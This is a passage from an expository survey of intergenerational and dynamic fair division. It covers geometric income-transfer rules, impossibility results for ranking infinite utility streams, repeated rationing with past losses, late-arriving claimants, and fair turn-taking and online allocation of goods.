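The case for the taxicab norm is that it measures changes in total income, which is what the rule divides. Continuity in the sup-norm is also reasonable to require, because if every generation's accounts are wrong by a cent, the errors should not add up to a large change in what one descendant receives. All rules with a constant share satisfy this requirement.

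Pointwise continuity is harder to defend. It excludes a share of ½ only because of incomes that grow without limit going back in time, and it isn't obvious why a rule should ignore an enormous inheritance because it is old. The restriction also requires an endless past. If there were a first generation, every award would depend on finitely many incomes, and every geometric rule would be pointwise continuous. But balance depends only on the shares of future generations, so a rule that wastes income would violate it even if there were a first generation.

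In claims problems with infinitely many agents, claims far down the list caused the difficulty. Independence of a future income prevents any similar difficulty with an endless sequence of generations.

### Why income moves only forwards

Feasibility and independence together rule out any transfer to an earlier generation. The awards of everyone up to a given generation would be the same if nobody after it earned anything, so their total cannot exceed what those generations earned. The family therefore excludes pensions that workers pay to the retired and public debt that later taxpayers repay.

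This is a serious restriction if later generations are richer. Suppose three successive generations earn 10, 20 and 40, nobody else earns anything, and everyone keeps half of what they have and passes on the rest. The three earners' awards are 5, 12½ and 26¼, and the generations after them share the other 26¼. The first generation, the poorest of the three, gives up half its income and gets nothing back. Whatever share everyone keeps, it can never end up with more than its own 10.

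The natural defence of independence is that a generation consumes its award before anyone knows what its descendants will earn. This is convincing for ore or timber, which later generations cannot send back to earlier ones, just as countries cannot send water upstream. It is less convincing for money, because governments can borrow against future income and adjust the repayments when that income arrives. Accepting the axiom then means taking a view about who should bear the risk, and anyone who wants richer descendants to help pay for their poorer ancestors has to reject it.

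## Can infinitely many generations be treated impartially?

Geometric rules treat generations differently according to their position, because income can only move forwards in time. Other researchers, beginning with Tjalling Koopmans and Peter Diamond in the 1960s, have looked for evaluations that ignore position altogether. They take up Frank Ramsey's 1928 objection that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible". They rank whole streams of utility rather than dividing anything, so they assume that the generations' utilities are comparable.

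Full anonymity requires a ranking to count any rearrangement of a stream as neither better nor worse than the original. Dubey and Laguzzi (2021) point out in *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams* that a ranking can satisfy this alone by treating all streams as equally good. Full anonymity is hard to combine with the Pareto principle, under which one stream is better than another if some generation gains and none loses.

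### A gain without a loss

Suppose every generation after 0 has a utility of 1 and all the others have 0. Now move the whole stream one place earlier.

| Generation | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Shifted | … | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

The shift only rearranges the utilities, so by full anonymity the two streams are equally good. But generation 0 has gained and nobody has lost, so by the Pareto principle the shifted stream is better. No ranking can satisfy both requirements, even if it leaves other pairs of streams unranked.

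This can't happen in a finite population, because rearranging finitely many utilities leaves their total unchanged, while a gain without a loss would raise it. With infinitely many generations, the conflict can arise even if there is a first generation. The streams 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … each contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so each is a rearrangement of the other.

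One could weaken the Pareto principle to apply only when every generation gains. Whether this helps depends on which utility levels are possible. Suppose they include a chain that continues without end in both directions, such as …, ¼, ⅓, ½, ⅔, ¾, …. We can give each generation a different level from the chain, then move every generation up to the next level. Everybody gains, but full anonymity ranks the two streams equally because they contain the same levels. If there is no such chain, full anonymity is compatible with the weaker principle. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, construct a numerical measure of welfare that satisfies both. It also ranks a stream higher whenever nobody loses and all but finitely many generations gain.

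When utilities are whole numbers from 1 upwards, their measure favours the stream with fewer generations at level 1. If these counts are equal and finite, it compares the counts at level 2, and so on. If both streams have infinitely many generations at the level being compared, they tie. The measure is fully anonymous, but it has a serious drawback: the stream 1, 100, 1, 100, … ties with 1, 1, 1, 1, …, although infinitely many generations are 99 units better off in the first.

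### Rearranging finitely many generations

Most writers adopt a weaker axiom, finite anonymity, which concerns only rearrangements that move finitely many generations. The shift moves all of them, so the axiom does not apply to it and the contradiction disappears. A series of results shows which other desirable properties a ranking can have under finite anonymity.

Diamond proved in 1965 that no complete ranking satisfies finite anonymity, the Pareto principle and continuity in the sup-norm, which measures the distance between two utility streams by the largest difference in any generation's utility. To see why, suppose generation 1 has a utility of 0, and each positive fraction up to 1 is the utility of exactly one later generation.

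- Ten of these generations have 1, 9/10, 8/10 and so on down to 1/10. Give generation 1 the utility of 1, give the generation that had 1 the 9/10, and continue down the chain until the generation that had 1/10 gets 0.
- This moves only eleven generations, so by finite anonymity the new stream is as good as the old one. Generation 1 has gained 1, and ten others have lost 1/10 each.
- With a chain of a thousand steps, the losses are only 1/1,000 each. As the chains get longer, the streams approach one in which generation 1 gains 1 and nobody loses.
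- By continuity, that stream is no better than the original. By the Pareto principle, it is better.

The argument never uses completeness, so leaving some streams unranked doesn't avoid the conflict. But it does depend on measuring distance with the sup-norm. If we measure distance by adding up the differences instead, the losses total 1 however long the chain is, and the streams don't converge.

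Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that complete rankings satisfying finite anonymity and the Pareto principle exist. He also found one that is continuous under a stricter notion of closeness than Diamond's, according to *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity* (Estevan, Maura and Valero, 2024).

In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no numerical measure of welfare, continuous or not, can satisfy both finite anonymity and the Pareto principle. A proof needs only utilities of 0 and 1. Number the generations from 0, and label each generation after 0 with a different fraction between 0 and 1, using every fraction. For any real number *p* between 0 and 1, let stream A(*p*) give 1 to the generations whose label is below *p* and 0 to all other generations. Let B(*p*) be the same except that generation 0 also gets 1.

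By the Pareto principle, B(*p*) must have a higher number than A(*p*), which leaves a gap between the two numbers. If *q* is larger than *p*, then A(*q*) is better than B(*p*). Moving the 1 from generation 0 in B(*p*) to a generation whose label lies between *p* and *q* gives a result as good as B(*p*), and A(*q*) is better than that result for infinitely many generations and worse for none. The gaps for different values of *p* therefore don't overlap. This is impossible for uncountably many values of *p*, by the same counting argument that Stovall used for division rules.

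*On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) describes a 2009 theorem that the impossibility remains, again with only two utility levels, even if the Pareto principle applies only when infinitely many generations gain. Dubey and Laguzzi's measure avoids this impossibility because their Pareto principle applies only when all but finitely many generations gain.

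Svensson's rankings are complete, but nobody can write one down. William Zame (2007) and Luc Lauwers (2010) proved that any such ranking would produce mathematical objects that have no explicit description. To illustrate Lauwers's version, suppose two parties, Red and Blue, alternate in office. Given any infinite list of dates, Red takes over at the first, Blue at the second, Red at the third, and so on. Each party has a stream in which the generations it governs have 1 and all others have 0. A complete ranking determines, for every list of dates, whether Red's stream is better than Blue's.

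- Suppose it isn't. Delete the first date. The old Blue periods now belong to Red, and the old Red periods belong to Blue, except for the first, which belongs to nobody. The Red stream is now better.
- Suppose the Red stream is better. Delete the first date again, so that the parties trade places. Then delete the dates at which some later Red periods begin and end, which hands those periods to Blue. Finitely many such deletions make up for the generations that Blue lacks from the first period. The Red stream is then no longer better.

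Every infinite list of dates therefore contains infinite lists of both kinds. Mathematicians call such a classification non-Ramsey. To prove that one exists, they need some form of the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain objects exist without giving a way to find them. So a planner who wants a usable ranking must give up either completeness or part of the Pareto principle.

### Incomplete rankings

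Gale's overtaking criterion ranks one stream above another if its running total eventually stays ahead. The criterion is explicit and satisfies finite anonymity and the Pareto principle, but it leaves some streams unranked. For example, it does not rank 1, 0, 1, 0, … against 0, 1, 0, 1, …, because their running totals are equal after every even period and the first is ahead after every odd one.

Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, object that overtaking still depends on the order of the generations, an order Ramsey thought irrelevant. There is also no obvious way to apply it if infinitely many people live at the same time. They instead propose permutation invariance, which requires that if one stream is at least as good as another, it remains so when we rearrange both in the same way. In the opening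 example, the shifted stream can be better than the original, provided it stays better whenever we rearrange both in this way.

This axiom is compatible with the Pareto principle, but together they rule out completeness. Consider an odd stream that gives 1 to the odd-numbered generations and 0 to the others, and an even stream that does the reverse. Exchanging each odd generation with the next even one turns each stream into the other, so neither can be better. Suppose they are equally good. If generation 1 in the odd stream then drops to 0, exchanging each even generation with the next odd one shows that the new stream must also tie with the even stream. The new stream would then tie with the original odd stream, which violates the Pareto principle because generation 1 is worse off and nobody is better off. The odd and even streams must therefore remain unranked.

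We can rank two streams exactly when adding up their differences in utility, without regard to order, settles the comparison. If the only possible utilities are 0 and 1, one stream is at least as good as another when finitely many generations are worse off in it and at least as many are better off. Goodman and Lederman prove that no ranking satisfying their two axioms can compare more pairs than this. When each stream has any finite number of utility levels, ranking by this sum again compares as many pairs as possible, provided that mixing both streams with a third in the same proportions never reverses a comparison. The axioms therefore make the gaps in the ranking unavoidable.

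*The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (Nakamura, 2026) keeps completeness and continuity but weakens the Pareto principle, so that it applies only if every generation gains at least some fixed amount. The resulting criterion ranks streams by their long-run average utility, where that average exists. The table compares it with the other criteria.

| First stream | Second stream | Overtaking | Order-free sum | Long-run average | Dubey and Laguzzi's measure |
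|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … | first better | first better | equal | equal |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … | unranked | unranked | equal | equal |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, … | first better | unranked | first better | equal |

The streams in each row are rearrangements of each other, so only the last column satisfies full anonymity. Nakamura defends completeness and continuity as important for economic applications. But the average does not depend on what happens to any finite number of generations, so a famine lasting a thousand generations would not change it. Leaving some streams unranked seems easier to accept than that.

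### Choosing among feasible streams

A planner only needs to choose a feasible stream, not rank every conceivable one. Which streams are feasible depends on the technology. In 1986 Larry Epstein studied economies with a single good, including those with a linear technology, where whatever a generation leaves grows at a constant rate. In the earlier example, where a stock of 1 doubles between periods and everyone can have ½ forever, a stream is feasible if its total value, at prices of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, is at most 1. Consumption can also grow, but only if the first generation consumes less than ½.

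Piacquadio's *Intergenerational Egalitarianism* (2014) describes Epstein's result as a dilemma between development and equality. In 1991, Geir Asheim proposed a way out for certain technologies. In his proposal, justice only rules out unjust streams, such as those in which early generations live well at the expense of later ones. If people care about their descendants, that altruism can then justify growth.

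Asheim and colleagues, whose model of a growing resource appeared in the previous section, apply impartiality directly to the choice of a consumption stream. Their axiom, named after Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen, rules out a stream if any feasible stream can be rearranged across generations to give some generation more and none less. The rearrangement may involve infinitely many generations. If the technology is productive, a stream satisfies the axiom if and only if it is efficient and consumption never falls.

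To see why consumption can't fall, suppose the planner chooses 0.6 for the first generation and 0.4 for every later one. The first generation could instead consume 0.4. The extra 0.2 it leaves would double, so the second generation could have 0.8 without affecting later generations. Exchanging the first two amounts gives 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, …, which is better than the chosen stream for the first generation and no worse for any other.

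Conversely, suppose the chosen stream is efficient and never falls. Rearranging it can't lower its cost, because later units cost less and the largest amounts already come last. If a rearrangement of some other stream improved on the chosen one, that other stream would cost more than the chosen one, so it wouldn't be feasible. Full anonymity causes no contradiction here because the axiom compares the choice only with feasible streams, and a rearrangement may not be feasible.

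The axiom protects later generations much better than earlier ones. If every generation leaves 95% of the stock, consumption starts at 0.05 and rises by 90% each period. The first four generations get less than ½, the amount every generation could have had. This choice is still efficient, time consistent and resource monotonic, and it satisfies the Suppes–Sen axiom. A planner who finds this choice unfair to the first generation needs a further axiom to exclude it.

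These results depend on the resource growing. If it doesn't grow, rearranging a stream never changes how much of the resource it uses, so the axiom requires only efficiency and allows the first generation to eat everything. An axiom that favours transfers from richer to poorer generations would forbid this, but it would also forbid every other unequal division, and equal positive shares are impossible among infinitely many generations.

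### Several goods

With several goods, efficiency and equity can conflict even between two generations. Piacquadio gives an example, which we illustrate with grain and timber. Generation A has two units of grain and one of timber to share with a later generation B. Grain left for B shrinks by half, while timber left for B doubles. A values timber 1½ times as much as grain, and B values grain 1½ times as much as timber.

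One efficient division gives A the two units of grain and lets the timber grow into two units for B. Each values its own bundle at 2 and the other's at 3, so each envies the other. They can't exchange bundles, because B's two units of timber don't exist while A is alive. Every other efficient division makes one of them worse off, and that one still envies the other.

Piacquadio therefore considers two much weaker axioms. The first requires that no generation receive less of every good than some fraction of another's bundle. The second requires that, when two generations have the same preferences, neither prefer that fraction of the other's bundle to its own. No efficient rule satisfies both axioms, however small the fraction. The proof uses only four generations and a technology that never changes, so the conflict arises even without an infinite future.

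Efficient rules can fully satisfy one of the axioms among all generations. Giving everyone a bundle of equal value at fixed prices satisfies the first, and egalitarian equivalence satisfies the second. Other efficient rules fully satisfy both axioms between neighbouring generations, but allow enormous inequality between distant ones. Piacquadio argues that this is a reason to treat generations differently according to their place in time, since people can compare themselves with their parents more easily than with remote descendants.

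These rules resolve the conflict only for finitely many generations. To extend them to an endless future, Piacquadio assumes that the conflict no longer arises after some date. Either an efficient division can give all later generations bundles of equal value at fixed prices, or they all have the same preferences and an efficient division can make them equally well off. Neither assumption holds if the goods never grow.

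### Does dividing income avoid the conflict?

Algaba and colleagues contrast their geometric rules with the literature on ranking streams, and write that in their analysis "no such tradeoff exists" between impartiality and the Pareto principle. This is correct, but it doesn't mean their rules reconcile the two.

Their model includes only streams with a finite total, which excludes the stream in the opening example. Full anonymity and the Pareto principle do not conflict among such streams, because ranking them by their totals satisfies both. This ranking is also complete, explicit and numerical.

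Their theorem also doesn't require anonymity or balance. Suppose we add anonymity, which means that exchanging two generations' incomes exchanges their awards. If only generation 0 has an income, exchanging any two of the others changes nothing, so all the others must receive the same amount. There are infinitely many of them, so that amount must be zero. A geometric rule with a retention share of ½ therefore violates anonymity, because it gives generation 1 a quarter of the income. Anonymity also requires every generation to have the same share, which leaves only the no-transfer and full-transfer rules.

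The full-transfer rule satisfies anonymity only because nobody consumes anything, and every generation with an income would be better off keeping it. Balance excludes this rule, leaving only the no-transfer rule. A geometric rule that passes income to descendants who consume it must therefore treat generations differently according to their position.

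## What do the axioms require when claims or goods arrive over time?

Each generation in an endless sequence has one income and receives one award. A finite group may instead face a series of divisions. For example, the same regions share a national budget every year, researchers join a computing cluster one after another, and separated parents divide a child's weeks. Early awards may have to be made before anyone knows what the later claims or goods will be, so axioms written for a single division need to be restated.

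### Repeated shortages

Suppose farmers A and B draw water from a reservoir in two dry years. In the first year A claims 100 units and B claims 300, and the reservoir holds 100. In the second year each claims 300, and the reservoir holds 300. An official could divide each year's water separately, or treat both years as one problem in which A claims 400 units, B claims 600, and there are 400 to divide. The table shows what A and B receive in total.

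| Rule | Each year separately | Both years as one problem | Past losses added to second-year claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 175, 225 | 160, 240 | 150, 250 |
| CEA | 200, 200 | 200, 200 | 200, 200 |
| CEL | 150, 250 | 100, 300 | 100, 300 |

The proportional rule gives claimants a quarter of their claims in the first year and half in the second. Dividing each year separately therefore favours A, who makes most of their claims in the second year. It also favours A under CEL, because A claims only 100 in the first year and so can't lose more than that, while B loses 200. Dividing the two years as one problem makes up for this difference.

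The choice depends on whether an unmet claim lasts. An unpaid debt does, but water can't save last year's crop.

The last column follows Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues, whose model adds a history of past claims and awards to the present claims problem. The past awards may have come from any method. Their procedure has three steps:

- Add each agent's past losses to the present claim.
- Apply an ordinary rule to these adjusted claims. This gives agent *i* a tentative award *tᵢ*.
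- Give agent *i* the amount min{*cᵢ*, *tᵢ* + λ}, where *cᵢ* is the present claim and λ makes the awards add up to the endowment.

Under the proportional rule, the farmers get 25 and 75 in the first year and lose 75 and 225. Their adjusted claims in the second year are 375 and 525, so they get 125 and 175 of the 300 units.

This procedure suits some rules better than others. Both farmers received a quarter of their claims in the first year, so by the standard of the proportional rule neither was treated worse. But the procedure counts absolute losses, so it favours B in the second year. CEL also compares absolute losses, so its last two columns match.

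History does not affect CEA awards. Adding past losses only raises claims, so anyone whose adjusted claim is below the common award also has a present claim below it and receives that claim in full. Everyone else receives either their present claim or an equal amount, as they would without a history.

*Aggregator operators for dynamic rationing* (Moreno-Ternero and Vidal-Puga, 2021) also extends ordinary rules to a fixed group with repeated shortages. According to Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues, this earlier model summarizes each agent's past awards in an index, such as an average or the award from one chosen period, and uses it as a baseline for the present division. An average of past awards doesn't record how much an agent had claimed, whereas the newer model keeps both claims and awards.

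### Axioms that a history can break

Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues prove that their procedure preserves anonymity, equal treatment of equals, continuity, scale invariance, resource monotonicity and the reasonable lower bound. Equal treatment now applies only to agents with the same present claim, total past claims and total past awards.

The procedure can violate consistency, population monotonicity, self-duality, claims monotonicity and both composition axioms. For example, consistency can fail when three agents claim 60, 100 and 200 from an endowment of 240 and only agent 1 has past losses, which total 240. The adjusted claims are then 300, 100 and 200.

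- The proportional rule gives tentative awards of 120, 40 and 80.
- Agent 1 can take only 60. The other two split the remaining 60 equally, so the awards are 60, 70 and 110.
- If agent 1 leaves with 60, the others divide 180 in proportion to their claims and get 60 and 120.

The equal split in the last step of the procedure causes the change. It can also raise an agent's award when someone new arrives. In an example from the paper, one agent's award rises from about 1.2 to 2 when a newcomer arrives with a present claim of 1 and past losses of 100. Because the newcomer's adjusted claim is so large, the procedure sets aside most of the endowment for the newcomer, who can't take it, and then splits it equally among the others.

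Dividing an amount in instalments can also change the agents' totals. With present claims of 10, 5 and 2 and past losses of 5, 5 and 18, the procedure based on CEL divides 15 units into 9, 4 and 2. If 5 units arrive first and 10 later, the totals are 8, 5 and 2, because agents 1 and 2 split agent 3's surplus after each instalment.

The paper also lists order preservation in losses among the properties that survive, but this is a mistake. The property requires that if one agent's present claim and past grievance are both at least as large as another's, the first agent must lose at least as much now. Suppose two agents each claim 100 from an endowment of 100, and only agent 1 has a past loss, also of 100. The property then requires agent 1 to lose at least as much as agent 2, but the procedure based on CEL gives agent 1 everything, so agent 2 bears the whole loss. No rule that compensates people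 for past losses could satisfy this property.

Two axioms characterize the procedure's last step. Balanced treatment requires that any two agents who get less than their present claims gain equally over their tentative awards. Non-arbitrariness requires that an agent whose award rises from a lower tentative amount to a full claim gain no more than agents who still get less than their claims.

To see why these axioms are enough, let μ be the amount that each agent who remains short of their claim gains over their tentative award. If μ were negative, nobody could gain and some would lose, so the awards would add up to less than the endowment. So μ is at least zero, which means that anyone whose tentative award reaches their claim must get the full claim, and the formula above follows.

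Both axioms take the tentative awards as given, so the theorem doesn't justify adding past losses at full value over, for instance, giving recent losses more weight. Anyone who wants consistency can also reject balanced treatment. In the example, one could give each agent the same fraction of their adjusted claim, capped at their present claim. The awards would be 60, 60 and 120, and they wouldn't change when agent 1 left. The same method works for any parametric rule.

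### Claimants who may still arrive

A court may announce awards before every creditor has come forward. Population monotonicity then prevents a late claim from raising any earlier award, but it doesn't limit how far awards may fall. Suppose one creditor claims 100 from an estate of 100, and then a second creditor arrives. If the newcomer claims 9,900, the proportional rule cuts the first award from 100 to 1. If the newcomer claims 200, CEL cuts it to 0. CEA and the Talmud rule leave the first creditor at least 50, whatever the newcomer claims.

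Harless (2017), in *Wary of the worst*, measures this protection by a rule's guarantee. The guarantee is the smallest fraction of an original award that an agent can be left with, across all problems with given numbers of original agents and newcomers.

When *m* newcomers arrive, no rule can guarantee an original agent more than 1/(1 + *m*) of what it received before. Suppose 1 + *m* agents each claim the whole endowment. At least one of them gets no more than 1/(1 + *m*) of it, but would have received all of it if it had arrived first and alone. Adding original agents who claim nothing extends the argument to larger original groups.

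Many rules reach this limit. Harless shows that a consistent and resource monotonic rule does so exactly when it meets the reasonable lower bound. Harless then narrows the choice by also requiring protection for newcomers. Suppose an agent claims 100 from an empty estate, and a newcomer arrives with a claim of 200 and 200 units to cover it. CEA gives each agent 100, so the newcomer bears the whole loss. The Talmud rule gives them 50 and 150, so each bears half the loss.

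A dual guarantee is the fraction of their original loss that the original agents are sure to keep bearing in such cases. The Talmud rule is the only consistent rule that maximizes both guarantees.

Protecting agents on average leads to a different rule. Suppose ten agents claim 10 each and receive it from an estate of 100, and then a newcomer claims 1,000. The Talmud rule cuts the original awards to 5, while CEA cuts them only to about 9.1. Harless defines the group guarantee as the smallest possible average of the fractions that the original agents keep. With *n* original agents and *m* newcomers, it can't exceed *n*/(*n* + *m*), which is 10/11 here. Among consistent rules that are continuous in the endowment, only CEA always reaches this limit. In the corresponding theorem for losses, the only such rule is CEL, so no such rule can give both groups the strongest protection on average.

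### Awards that nobody can take back

Harless lets the court reduce awards when newcomers arrive. That is impossible if people have already used what they received. Kash, Procaccia and Shah (2014), in *No Agent Left Behind*, study a computing cluster where an agent's award can grow later but can't shrink. A known number of agents, *n*, arrive one at a time and stay. Each needs several resources, such as processors and memory, in fixed proportions.

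The equal-division lower bound carries over easily, because a planner can reserve an equal share for everyone still to come. The efficiency axiom has to change, since using everything at once would leave nothing for later arrivals. Kash and colleagues therefore require only that when *k* of the *n* agents are present, no other division of *k*/*n* of each resource among them would make one better off and none worse off.

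This weaker requirement still conflicts with no-envy when there are at least three agents and two resources. Suppose agent 1 uses nine times as large a fraction of the processors as of the memory, and agent 2 does the reverse.

- When two of the three agents have arrived, efficiency requires them to use at least two-thirds of some resource.
- If each had less than 60% of the resource they mainly need, they would together use less than 60% + 6⅔%, or two-thirds, of either resource. At least one of them must therefore have 60% or more.
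- If agent 3 has the same needs as that agent, at most 40% of that resource is left, and agent 3 envies the earlier arrival.

There would be no conflict if all three agents were known in advance. If agents 1 and 3 had the same needs, each agent could have 9/19, or about 47%, of the resource they mainly need.

Kash and colleagues weaken each axiom in turn. Dynamic no-envy allows an agent to envy someone who arrived earlier only if that person has received nothing since the agent arrived. A rule therefore cannot give more to anyone whom a newcomer already envies. The 2013 version of *No Agent Left Behind* describes a rule that satisfies both this axiom and efficiency. At each arrival, the rule raises the lowest shares until the agents present have used *k*/*n* of some resource. In the example, agents 1 and 2 get 60% each, and agent 3 gets 33%, exactly an equal share.

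The alternative is to keep no-envy and weaken efficiency again, so that the division need only be efficient among divisions that can still avoid envy whatever the later agents need. If the rule treats agents 1 and 2 alike, it can give them at most 47% each before agent 3 arrives. Together they use only 53% of each resource until then, instead of 67%, but agent 3 can also have 47%.

Both rules meet the equal-division lower bound, and neither rewards an agent for misreporting their needs. The choice is between leaving resources idle and letting early arrivals keep an advantage. Waiting wastes any resource that can't be saved for later, such as processor time. Early arrival is a weak reason for a larger share if everyone contributed equally to the cluster.

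### Taking turns

Suppose two agents share something only one can use at a time, such as a toy or a holiday home. Time is divided into infinitely many slots, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each slot goes to one agent. With a discount factor of 0.9, each slot is worth 90% as much as the one before. If all the slots together are worth 1, slot *t* is worth 0.1 × 0.9^(*t*−1).

Strict alternation gives the first agent slots 1, 3, 5 and so on, which are worth 0.1/(1 − 0.81), or 52.6% of the total. The second agent gets 47.4%. *Fairly taking turns* (Mackenzie and Komornik, 2023) describes several ways to reach an exact half, even though the slots are indivisible.

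| Method | First agent's slots | Final shares | Largest lead at any date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation | 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 52.6%, 47.4% | 10 points |
| First agent takes every slot that fits within a half | 1 to 6, 12, 72, … | 50%, 50% | 47 points |
| Next slot goes to whoever has less so far | 1, 4, 6, 7, … | 50%, 50% | 10 points |

The first six slots are worth about 46.9% of the total value. Adding any one of slots 7 to 11 would take the first agent past 50%, but adding slot 12 brings the agent's share to 49.994%. The next slot small enough to fit is slot 72. The agent keeps adding slots in this way, and the share approaches exactly 50%.

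Giving each slot to the agent who has less so far also works. Suppose the next slot would take whichever agent received it past a half. Then the two agents' totals so far, plus twice the value of the slot, would exceed 1. But their totals, plus the slot and everything after it, equal exactly 1, so the slot would have to be worth more than all later slots combined. That is impossible with a discount factor of 0.9, because the later slots are together always worth nine times as much as the present one. The agent with less can therefore always take the next slot without passing a half. Since neither agent ends above a half and their shares add up to 1, each gets exactly a half.

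By the same argument, *n* agents with identical preferences can each get exactly 1/*n* if the future is always worth at least *n* − 1 times the present slot. A discount factor of 0.9 is enough for up to ten agents. If the agents are less patient, the result can fail because the first slot alone may be worth more than 1/*n* to everyone.

Differences in patience make exact equality harder to achieve. An agent with a discount factor of ½ can divide the slots into two sets of equal value only by separating slot 1 from all the others. A more patient agent values the later slots together more than slot 1. The two can still avoid envy if one divides the slots into two sets it values equally and the other chooses between them.

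Mackenzie and Komornik show that three agents, who may differ in patience, can each get at least a third by their own valuation if each values the future at least twice as much as the present slot. Brandl and Mackenzie (2023), in *Patience Ensures Fairness*, prove that *n* agents can each get at least 1/*n* if each values the future at least 2*n* − 1 times as much as the present slot. For four agents with constant discount factors, this means factors of at least 7/8. Brandl and Mackenzie don't show that this much patience is necessary.

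Brandl and Mackenzie's no-envy theorem requires agents to be more patient and never to prefer a later slot to an earlier one. The second condition ensures everyone agrees that slots 1, 4, 7 and so on are together worth at least a third of the total. Such agreements let Brandl and Mackenzie cut a set of slots to one agent's exact valuation while ensuring that all the agents can still divide both parts further. They can then use a procedure for dividing a cake without envy.

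These constructions need information about the future. Mackenzie and Komornik call a method myopic if it assigns the first *t* slots using only the agents' values for those slots. No myopic method can always give each of two agents at least half, even if both are patient enough and prefer earlier slots. Suppose both value slot 1 at 0.39, and the method gives it to agent 1. The remaining values may turn out as follows:

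| Agent | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | All later slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

If agent 1 also gets any of slots 2 to 4, agent 2 thinks agent 1 has at least 0.52. If agent 1 gets none of them, agent 1 has at most 0.49. In either case, one agent gets less than half by their own valuation. Mackenzie and Komornik also prove that if a method always gives two agents at least half each, some agent can gain by misreporting their patience.

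Strict alternation avoids both problems if everyone prefers earlier slots, because it needs no information about how much anyone values them. It is only approximately fair, since the second agent envies the first. But the envy disappears if we ignore the first agent's first slot, because each of the second agent's slots then comes before the first agent's corresponding slot. This property, called envy-freeness up to one good, holds at every date as well as in the limit. When people are patient, the discounted value of a single slot is small, so the envy is small too.

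### Goods with unknown values

Time slots arrive in a known order, and their values usually fall. Donations to a food bank can arrive in any order. If goods are indivisible and nobody knows what will come next, even envy-freeness up to one good may be impossible to maintain. Suppose two agents both value the first good at 1. Call whoever receives it A and the other B. The next two goods may then have these values:

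| Agent | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | ½ | 1 |

- Good 2 must go to B. Otherwise A has both goods and B has nothing, and B still envies A after we ignore either good.
- If good 3 goes to A, B has a good worth ½ to them. Ignoring either of A's goods leaves one that B values at 1.
- If good 3 goes to B, A has a good worth 1 to them. Ignoring either of B's goods leaves one that A values at 2.

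Every way of assigning the goods as they arrive therefore fails by the third good. Patience doesn't remove the difficulty, which comes from not knowing the values in advance.

Stronger requirements can fail even when everyone has the same values. Envy-freeness up to any good requires that no agent envies another after we ignore any single good in the other's bundle. Suppose goods worth 1, 1 and 2 arrive in that order. Each of two agents must get one of the first two, because the division has to be fair if nothing more comes. Whoever gets the third then has goods worth 1 and 2, and the other agent is still envious when we ignore the smaller one. A planner who knew all three goods in advance could give the large good to one agent and the two small ones to the other. Aleksandrov and Walsh prove a similar impossibility for identical additive utilities, in a setting where algorithms given all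 the goods in advance can find the required allocations.

The order in which goods arrive matters. If they arrive from the most to the least valuable and everyone values them alike, giving each good to whoever has the least so far keeps the division envy-free up to any good at every date. The latest good in any bundle is its least valuable, so ignoring any good in the bundle removes at least as much value as ignoring the latest one. Mackenzie and Komornik use this argument for time slots.

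Partial knowledge of the future also helps. *Temporal Fair Division* cites work that obtains much better guarantees by using known probability distributions or machine-generated predictions. For example, if the agents' values for many goods are independent draws from one distribution, a planner can give each good to whoever values it most. Everyone then gets about the same number of goods and is unlikely to envy anyone.

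*Temporal Fair Division* (2024) studies how fair a division over time can be if the planner knows the whole future. In the example with A and B, this knowledge removes the conflict because the planner can give good 1 to B and good 2 to A. Neither then envies the other, and good 3 can go to either.
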